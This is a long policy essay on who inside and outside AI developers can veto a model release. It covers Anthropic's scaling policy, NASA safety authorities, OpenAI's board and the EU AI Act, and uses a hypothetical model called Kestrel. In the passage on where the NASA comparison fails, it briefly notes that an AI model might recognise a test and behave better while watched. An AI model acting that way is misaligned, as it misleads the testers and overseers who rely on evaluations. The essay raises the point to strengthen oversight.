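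The post of responsible scaling officer (RSO) dates back to the first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. At the time, Anthropic planned for its board to approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Version 2, in October 2024, dropped this approach because the best tests changed too quickly, and it expanded the RSO's duties. It also required the testers to write a Capability Report arguing that a model was far enough below the danger thresholds. According to an excerpt from version 2 in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the RSO already made the "ultimate determination" on that argument and decided questions about release.

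Determining whether a model had crossed a capability threshold became harder. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0.

Version 3 kept both signatures but changed what they mean. Under version 2, an RSO who believed a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards could point to a rule against going ahead. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones, but it would have had to invoke this exception openly. Version 3 dropped the implied promise to pause, apart from some commitments that depend on what competitors do. It instead requires the Risk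 Report to explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. An RSO who wants to refuse now has to defend a personal judgment against the chief executive's, often without a rule to support it.

Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3 but came to see it more favorably. They note Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. That incentive would have affected both signatories, and a shared bias of this kind makes a second signature less useful. Version 3 lets the two admit that a risk is high without automatically halting the company, so their reports may be more honest, though an honest report doesn't directly protect anyone if the model is still released. Williams and Freund also warn that Anthropic still largely grades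 its own work, and suggest requiring the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more skeptical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He counts the "veto points" held by the chief executive, the "CSO" (presumably the chief science officer, Kaplan), the board and the trust among the few commitments in version 3 that matter most. But he regards the document as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company. In an earlier post, he argued that Anthropic had become harder to trust because it had broken promises that people had relied on, although he welcomed its openness about the change.

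Anthropic's chief executive cannot change the policy alone. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This is a stronger safeguard than OpenAI's, which leaves the final decision to the chief executive. Still, Anthropic revised version 3 of the policy four times in less than five months. The April 29 revision strengthened oversight by letting the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The July revision narrowed guaranteed access to the full report from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

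Because version 3 relies so heavily on the RSO's judgment, it matters more than before whether the RSO can safely refuse to sign. Anthropic could make refusal safer without giving up its flexible approach to risk. The board could appoint the RSO and require the chief executive to get its consent before dismissing or replacing them. The policy could also require both signatories to tell the board whenever either declines to sign, so that an RSO who objected to Kestrel would not have to choose between giving in and bypassing the chief executive.

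## The case for giving safety staff a veto

A responsible scaling officer relies on a report that other people wrote when deciding whether to sign off on a release. Some of those people spent weeks finding out what Kestrel could break into, and a company could give them the power to stop the launch instead. The head of testing could then block Kestrel's release even if the chief executive and every other officer wanted it to go ahead.

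The first reason for a veto is that testers know details that tend to disappear as their findings pass up to executives in shorter and shorter summaries. For example, they might report that Kestrel broke into 14 of 20 test networks. The person who ran the test would also know that two of the six failures came from a faulty tool, and that Kestrel would probably have succeeded with another day's work.

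The testers' careers also depend less on the launch. A product manager who promised Kestrel by June looks bad if it is late, while a tester looks bad if it turns out to be dangerous. Testers still have some reason to favor the launch, since they may own shares in the company too, and few people want to be known for stopping their employer's biggest product.

Finally, a wrong release can do far more harm than a wrong delay. If releasing an unsafe model does 99 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, blocking the release is the better choice whenever the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds 1 percent. If the ratio is only nine to one, the cutoff rises to 10 percent. At either cutoff, it makes little sense to require testers to convince the chief executive that a model is dangerous before its launch can be stopped. But this argument only supports a low bar for stopping a release, no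 matter who decides. The case for giving testers that power depends on their knowledge and their distance from the launch.

### Checking whether anyone can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control requires more than a power to warn. Identifiable people or institutions must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, and they must answer for failing to use this power. An off switch is not enough, because someone needs the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use it.

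The paper asks every developer three questions. Who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, and who is accountable for going ahead? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it? An acceptable answer includes a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping procedure that someone has either used or tested under independent observation. If a company has neither used nor tested one, its answer is still acceptable if it says so.

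Kestrel's developer might answer the first question by stating that Ana Ruiz, the head of testing, has been able since March 2 to stop any release, that her team challenged eleven decisions this year and changed four of them, and that she stopped a launch in May. A statement that "our safety team is empowered to raise concerns" would provide none of these details. Anthropic's policy would lack the first, the person's name, because it gives only the title of responsible scaling officer.

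Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have companies write a record before each major decision, listing any objections and naming anyone who overrode a warning. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary naming whoever made the decision. The supervisor would keep the objectors' names confidential so that a junior employee could object safely. Testers without a veto would still benefit, because a chief executive who ignored them could not later claim that nobody had raised the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend.

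For now, the paper asks developers only to publish their answers. It would eventually give the power to stop a release to an independently funded supervisor whom the company could not dismiss, which is not quite a staff veto. It lists fifty older checks on power, such as referees and bank supervisors, as illustrations, not as evidence that the same checks would work for AI. Three of its four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

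### The night before Challenger

The Challenger launch is a much more detailed example. On January 27, 1986, the day before the space shuttle launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, learned that the temperature at launch was forecast to be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and cold made the rubber stiff. On the coldest previous flight, with the rings at 53 degrees, hot gas had leaked past a seal. In a conference call with NASA that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 degrees.

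George Hardy, an engineering manager at NASA's Marshall center, replied that he was "appalled" by the recommendation, according to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. He also said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, which gave the contractor a veto in practice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Then Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four executives, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart soon after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

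The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, denied having told Thiokol to reconsider. Lund explained that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove that they would fail, and he could not. Boisjoly could not either, because he had no data to quantify his concern. AI testers will often be in the same position, with a worrying pattern and no proof. A veto is of little use to them if they must first show that Kestrel will cause a disaster.

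It also matters who holds the veto. Lund more or less had one and gave it up when a superior asked him to think like a manager. Boisjoly would presumably have used a veto, but he told the commission he accepted management's right to hear the engineers and then decide.

Telling senior officials that Thiokol's engineers had objected might have been enough, without a veto. Four of those officials, including the launch director, did not know about the objections. The launch director testified that he would not have launched in that cold if he had known.

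NASA's safety staff had no part in the decision, and the commission found that nobody had thought to invite them to the call. The head of quality at Marshall reported to the director in charge of developing the hardware. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Mulloy had imposed a formal restriction on launches because of O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, but he then waived it six times in a row.

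### The authority NASA created after Columbia

The commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA. The agency set one up within months, but its head did not get that authority, and safety teams still relied on funding from the programs they were checking. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes this history. The board investigated the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, which broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003 after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing.

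NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem." The board found that this did not reflect reality. Safety staff had failed to assess warning signs properly and had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. This is a problem for supporters of a staff veto, because staff who have grown used to a danger may never use their veto.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority that would set technical standards, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and have sole power to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under the board's proposal, Mulloy could not have waived his own restriction.

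NASA extended the idea to all its spaceflight programs and created three Technical Authorities, for engineering, safety and health. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, from about 2008, if a project wanted an exception to a requirement that an authority was responsible for, the authority's answer was binding. The project could accept the answer, withdraw the request, or appeal through higher levels of management, up to the head of NASA.

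The authorities had much less power over everything else. They could formally dissent from a project's decision, but the project could generally proceed "at risk" while senior managers considered the dissent. In effect, NASA's experts could veto exceptions to the rules, but not bad decisions that broke no rule. If Kestrel's developer required an identity check for every user of a model above the cyber threshold, a similar authority could refuse to waive the check for a big customer. But if the testers thought Kestrel was dangerous for a reason no rule covered, they could only dissent. Such an authority would have fewer rules to enforce under version 3 of Anthropic's policy than under version 2.

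The Technical Authorities still exist. Under a NASA governance policy (2023), the agency appoints and funds them separately from the programs, although one official, the Associate Administrator, oversees both. They have not ended NASA's old habits. In 2024, thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Investigators traced the problems partly to a NASA program that valued its contractor's success above technical rigor, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). But NASA chose caution for the return trip. It judged the capsule unsafe and brought it back empty, and the astronauts came home on another spacecraft after more than eight months on the station, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

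### Where the comparison with AI fails

Thiokol's engineers had data from 24 earlier shuttle flights and a specific temperature to defend. Kestrel's testers may be the first people to see what it can do, and they may have no earlier accident or near miss to help them judge where the danger begins. Thiokol first suggested waiting until the afternoon, when the air would be warmer, but delaying Kestrel's release makes it safer only if somebody uses the time to improve its safeguards. Safety staff who veto an AI release therefore need to state what would lift the veto.

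A shuttle launch becomes irreversible within seconds. The closest equivalent for an AI model is publishing its weights, so the case for a staff veto is strongest there.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point to another difference, which is that an AI system may be able to understand a check and plan around it. If Kestrel, unlike an O-ring, can behave better because an engineer is watching, the evidence may mislead the testers, and their close knowledge of it is worth less.

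### Designing a veto that staff could use

Testers with a veto might be too cautious, as supporters of the chief executive warn. Columbia shows that safety staff can also be too relaxed, but testers might still hold Kestrel back for months over a remote danger without knowing how much the delay was hurting hospitals.

A time limit answers much of this objection. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes one for a hypothetical national project to build very advanced AI. Any employee who feared imminent and extreme harm could trigger an initial halt, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before training could resume, the technical teams would have to convince a board of experts that continuing did not pose an intolerable risk. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, which Thiokol's managers failed to do.

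A company could adapt the idea to Kestrel's release. The durations here are only examples.

| Who can stop the release | For how long | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Any tester | 2 days | A short written reason |
| The head of testing | 2 more weeks | The evidence, and what would lift the hold |
| The board | As long as it chooses | A written decision, after hearing the testers and the chief executive |

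The testers could stop Kestrel for 16 days at most, after which the launch could go ahead unless the board had blocked it. The chief executive could appeal to the board sooner and explain how the delay was harming hospitals. The company could require new evidence for each hold to keep the staff from renewing it forever. Sixteen days is long in a competitive industry but short compared with the months a developer may already spend testing a model and using it internally.

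A second objection is that management chooses the testers and can dismiss them, which would weaken their veto just as it weakens a responsible scaling officer's signature. Fixed terms would help, particularly if only the board could end one early. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms for their outside supervisor, along with a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor's staff and the developer's. The waiting period would not work for the testers because they already work for the developer.

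The paper also recommends that the supervisor record and review its decisions not to act. The paper's example of an unused power is the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years but did not use its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. Recording and reviewing such decisions would also be useful for testers, given how readily NASA's safety staff accepted risks.

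The hardest objection to answer is that safety staff are not accountable to anyone outside the company. The public did not elect them and cannot remove them if they block a useful model or let a dangerous one through. Written reasons would make their decisions easier to judge, and an appeal would move the dispute to the board, but the board is also part of the company. This is a good argument against letting employees block a model permanently, but a much weaker one against a hold of 16 days.

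### What safety staff can do today

It is unclear whether any developer gives its safety staff a binding veto. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have one. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer can probably block a release, but has so far been a founder, not one of the testers. At Amazon, senior leaders make the go/no-go decision, and Stelling and colleagues scored the company 10 percent on having designated people to advise and challenge management. Some companies may grant a veto in unpublished internal rules, but employees would find it hard to rely on one that nobody outside knew about.

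Most developers could offer a good channel for complaints more easily than a veto. NASA has had a formal process for dissent, in which managers must document their decision and give it to the dissenter. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, from about 2008, explains that the decision becomes part of the project's record and that the dissenter can appeal up to the head of the agency. A channel like this can replace a veto when the people in charge would act on a warning if they heard it, as the launch director testified he would have done before the Challenger launch in 1986, but not when the chief executive has read the warning and disagrees, or when the answer arrives after launch.

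Some laws also protect objectors from retaliation, which keeps them employed but does not stop a release. Yet a veto without this protection may be nearly as weak, because its holder may be afraid to use it. Toyota gives its factory workers both. Any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it.

Without a veto, an employee whose warnings have no effect may see no option but to resign and speak out, and can then no longer object to a launch from inside the company. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, criticized the company in The Atlantic after leaving it.

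## The case for the board or an independent trust

Testers who block Kestrel's release may fear for their jobs, because the chief executive can dismiss them. The board doesn't have this worry, since it has the power to dismiss the chief executive. If Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer disagreed about releasing Kestrel, the board could settle the dispute, and neither could punish it for its decision.

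A chief executive has to release products, while directors are responsible for the whole company and, at OpenAI and Anthropic, for its public mission. Directors may weigh a month's lost sales against a small chance of disaster more calmly than someone who has spent a year preparing the launch.

But directors often own shares, and shareholders who want a quick launch can usually vote them out. A company can reduce this pressure by letting people with no money at stake choose the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the board, and its trustees hold no shares in the company. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

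### What public benefit status permits

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Such companies pledge to serve a public purpose as well as their shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, says its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

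Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than shareholders' financial interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the advantage with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News in November 2026. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's estimated worth that its directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could delay Kestrel for three months to protect hospitals, and shareholders who sued over the lost revenue would have a weaker case. Anthropic warns investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reports.

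Public benefit status protects a board that wants to be cautious, but the duty to balance interests requires very little of directors. Directors who considered the hospitals and released Kestrel anyway could also say that they had done their duty, because the law does not set how much weight each interest gets. Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets only shareholders enforce the duty, so a hospital could not sue the directors for striking the balance badly.

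### How OpenAI's board gained a veto

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, let the company's leadership decide on releases and gave the board only the right to reverse those decisions. That right is of little use if the board learns of a release too late.

In September 2024 OpenAI gave some of its directors an earlier role. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would become an independent committee of the board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had been a member when OpenAI created the committee that May, but the new version had four other members:

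- Zico Kolter, the chair, who led the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. The announcement sets no time limit, so the committee could hold Kestrel back for as long as it remained dissatisfied, which is close to a veto.

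The committee would also approve a new framework with defined criteria for launches. This may be as valuable as the power to delay, because directors can set a demanding standard more easily before they face a finished product and a launch date. But the chief executive still has the final say on changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, unless the board steps in.

The next change came when OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025. It negotiated terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, because state attorneys general supervise nonprofits. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the foundation kept control of the new public benefit corporation through its power to appoint every director, and that the SSC, now a committee of the foundation, can veto safety-related decisions. These terms should be harder to weaken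 than a voluntary framework, because OpenAI cannot change them simply by publishing a new version. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, said that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

Fried doubts that the foundation is as independent as it looks. Nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board, and he says Altman selected the current board. A director could approve the company's growth plans and then have to decide, for the foundation, whether to stop the product those plans depend on.

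It is unclear whether the committee has ever delayed or vetoed a release. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI said the committee had reviewed the safety test results for o1, a model the company had just begun to release, but did not say that the committee had asked for any changes. A committee can also influence releases without a formal vote, for instance if executives postpone a launch when directors express doubts. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has this kind of informal influence or simply approves everything. OpenAI could help by publishing how often the committee has asked for a delay.

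### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board has used its greatest power once, when it dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it, and Gioino writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. At the time, the nonprofit's directors controlled the company, and investors could not vote them out.

The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the decision last. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. If the board had held firm, it might have been left governing a company with almost no staff while the same people built the same models elsewhere. Within five days it agreed to take Altman back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats, although D'Angelo kept his and later joined the SSC. Several prominent safety researchers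 eventually left to start competing companies.

Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, see a wider danger, which they call "Ben & Jerry's risk." When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts followed, several US states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth over six months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

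Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians of a company's mission can hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians want. Fried thinks this happened at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the directors most worried about safety left. The argument gives any board reason to consider how others will respond before it acts. But by Fried and Reiter's count, only three companies have given guardians this kind of power over investors, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if its board had not tried to remove Altman. Both failures also followed unusually provocative decisions, one to remove a popular leader and the other to take a side in one of the world's most bitter political disputes.

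If the board only delayed Kestrel for three weeks, employees would keep their leader, their jobs and most of the value of their shares, so few of them would have a reason to resign. This is a good reason to give the board a specific power over releases, because a board that can only dismiss the chief executive has to risk the whole company to stop one model. The risk of a revolt grows with the length of the delay, though. If the board blocked OpenAI's most important model for a year while rivals overtook it, staff and investors might resist as they did in 2023.

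Directors can prepare for that resistance. In 2023 OpenAI's board gave employees little explanation of why it had fired Altman, which made it easier for them to side with him. A board that blocked Kestrel could publish its reasons, set a date to review the evidence, and describe the safeguards that would change its mind, so that employees who disagreed would at least know what they had to fix.

### Who controls Anthropic

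Anthropic wanted a trust that could influence the company without running it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangement is meant to keep the trustees from having any financial interest in the company's success, so that they can balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. Anthropic created a special class of stock for the trust, and the number of directors the trust could elect was to rise over time and as the company raised more money.

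The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

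Under the plan for the listing, Anthropic will have five classes of shares, which separate voting power from a financial stake:

| Class | Who holds it | What the holder can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders through their own holdings | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
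| T (one share) | The LTBT | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' 50.1 percent applies to most shareholder votes, including elections for the directors the trust does not choose. Selling more shares to the public cannot dilute it. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The trust's share has no end date, but the Class F share disappears once the jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

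This arrangement shields the board from investors who might want Kestrel released quickly. Even if every public shareholder voted to replace directors who had delayed it, the founders could outvote them. But the founders would have to be willing to vote to keep those directors, and they also run the company whose release the board would be blocking.

### Why the trust cannot simply stop a release

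The trust cannot dismiss Amodei, the chief executive. Its formal power is over directors, and the board supervises him. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

The trust's majority on the seven-seat board is also less secure than it sounds. According to the Associated Press, the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding the majority of votes. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, will hold two of those three seats, The Straits Times reports. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

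Stock exchange rules normally require a listed company to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company," according to a Reuters report in The Standard, and it is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power has therefore helped the founders gain a say over the director who could break a tie.

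Suppose Amodei plans to release Kestrel and the trustees think this is a terrible mistake. If their advice fails, they have to work through the board:

1. They ask the directors they elected to vote for a delay.
2. If those directors refuse, the trustees replace the three whom they can remove without anyone's consent.
3. The new directors try to persuade the seventh, because three votes out of seven are not a majority.
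4. If they succeed, the board orders Amodei to hold Kestrel back, and can dismiss him if he refuses.

All this would be hard to finish within days of a planned launch. The trust has much more influence over what kind of directors will judge Anthropic's models in two years than over an imminent release.

A vacancy can weaken it further. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes. But by early October one of the trust's four seats was empty, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the company charter at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties, so he would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly over whether to overrule him. Anthropic may change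 this rule when it lists its shares, and the trust can reduce the problem by filling its seats quickly.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trustees have to consider that shareholders can take away their power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can check the trustees. The required share rises over time because commitment to the mission matters more as the technology becomes more powerful. Gioino describes this check as a "kill switch" that lets investors end the trust and remove the directors it appointed.

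Fried regards the switch as an improvement on OpenAI's structure. He argues that trustees who know investors can remove them will back down before that happens, so they can push the company in a safer direction without starting a fight they would lose. This is plausible for modest requests, such as another month of testing. But the trust matters most when a release is both very dangerous and very profitable, and that is when investors would have the strongest reason to use the switch.

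Anthropic's stock market listing will change who could overrule its trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can do so. They may be better judges of a safety dispute than outside investors, since many of them joined Anthropic because of its mission. But they also own a lot of its stock, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board that oversaw him.

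### When Anthropic's board and trust must approve

When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report. Either could therefore block it, which gives the trust a more direct power than replacing directors.

Suppose Kestrel could help someone make a biological weapon, a danger that the policy's thresholds cover, unlike hacking. Experts put the chance of a catastrophic attack with Kestrel's help at 2 percent. They also think that most of the attackers would otherwise use a rival's model, so releasing Kestrel would raise the overall chance of an attack by only 0.1 percentage points. If the report's case for release is that Kestrel adds only 0.1 points, it relies on marginal risk, and the board and the trust must approve it. If the case is instead that better safeguards have brought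 the 2 percent down to an acceptable level, the two executives can approve it alone.

It makes sense to single out the argument that a release adds little risk, because if every developer uses it, the total risk can keep growing even though each claim is true. Executives competing with other developers are badly placed to judge when the argument no longer justifies a release. The trustees own no shares that could gain value from a release, so they are better placed to reject the argument.

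When Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on marginal risk, the policy also requires the report to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and trust can use the description of those efforts to check whether a company that blames its rivals has tried to get everyone to slow down.

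The rule has two weaknesses. The policy does not define a "major role," and the executives who would otherwise sign alone have some freedom to present a case as resting on good safeguards. The approval also applies only to the Risk Report, so if Anthropic released Kestrel between reports, the board and trust might not consider the argument until people were already using the model. Requiring their approval before any release that relies on marginal risk would fix the second problem.

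The trust can request an outside review, and Anthropic then needs the trust's approval to choose the reviewers. The reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. Their organization must not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial stake in the company or close personal ties to anyone who works there. The reviewers assess whether the evidence is sufficient and the reasoning sound, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. When a decision requires the trust's approval, the trust could wait for the review before voting.

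### Can directors judge a model?

Directors get most of their information from managers. OpenAI's SSC is briefed on major releases by company leaders, whose decisions it may have to stop. If the briefing on Kestrel left out a tester's warning, the committee might not know that it should use its veto. According to Gioino, former OpenAI directors have testified that Altman misled them.

The best reply is to give directors information that managers do not control. OpenAI said in 2024 that the SSC would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. Anthropic goes further. It sends employees' criticisms of each Risk Report to its board and trust, and regularly briefs the trust on testing and safeguards. A board could also hire technical advisers who answer only to the directors. Directors need to hear about serious disagreements, even if they don't hear about everything else. Challenger's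 launch director, for example, did not hear about the engineers' objections before the launch.

Another problem is that most boards meet only a few times a year, while an AI company may release several models or updates in a month. Fried warns that requiring the agreement of a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. If Anthropic needed a full board meeting to fix a minor fault in Claude, the board would do more harm than good.

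A board can be useful without reviewing every release. It could require its approval only when a model has reached the highest danger threshold, when the company plans to publish the weights, or when the safety staff object. This would cover Kestrel but not a small update to an older model. A committee of a few directors could meet by video the next day, and the company could warn them about a difficult case weeks ahead, during testing.

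Some people also doubt that directors know enough about AI. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both to the board, but neither made his career in AI research. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the full board the power to approve certain reports and does not mention this committee. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

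This objection is strongest when the test results are ambiguous. A director who has never tried to get around a model's refusals may not notice that the testers gave up too early, or that Kestrel behaved better because it recognized the test. At least one member of any committee with a veto should be able to notice these problems, as Kolter presumably can at OpenAI, and outside reviewers can help the rest. But whether to accept a 1 percent chance of disaster in return for better protection for hospitals is not mainly a technical question. Narasimhan's experience with new medicines, where a company must also decide whether its evidence of safety is good enough, may be as useful here as a background in machine learning.

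Outsiders have little say over who the trustees are. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This keeps executives and investors from choosing friendlier trustees, but nobody outside the trust can easily replace trustees who have become careless or too close to management. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public. Anthropic could publish it so that people who are supposed to rely on the trust could at least see how many votes it would take to dissolve the trust.

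## What European and Californian law say about who decides

A board or a trust may stop a dangerous release, but the people the release would harm did not choose its members. Governments have begun to set their own rules. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both cover the most capable general-purpose models, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have to comply with both. Neither law requires a company to get government approval before it releases a model. The company still decides, but it has to assess the risks first and disclose much of what it finds. The EU can also take a model off its market afterward, and in an emergency it may be able to keep one from going on sale, but SB 53 gives California neither power.

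### Which models the AI Act treats as most dangerous

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk," its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 51, the Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model that used less computation, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

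Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The Commission could therefore hear about a model like Kestrel while the developer is still training it.

Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm.
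- Assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers.

These duties fall on the company as a whole. The Act does not specify who in the company must make the release decision, or what should happen when the safety staff and the chief executive disagree. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt the developer from them, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes, although free models that pose no systemic risk are excused from some of the Act's lesser paperwork.

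### What companies promise when they sign the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires companies to reduce their risks but doesn't specify how far. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025, gives much more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab48. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but it still has to obey the Act. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Such a developer can design its own methods, but it has less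 assurance that the Commission will accept them.

In the commitment that bears most directly on release, signatories to the Code agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model, or keep it off the market, and then assess the risks again. Each company sets its own levels of acceptable risk in advance, explains why it chose them, and leaves a safety margin for error. The company therefore makes the first judgment about whether its model is too dangerous to release.

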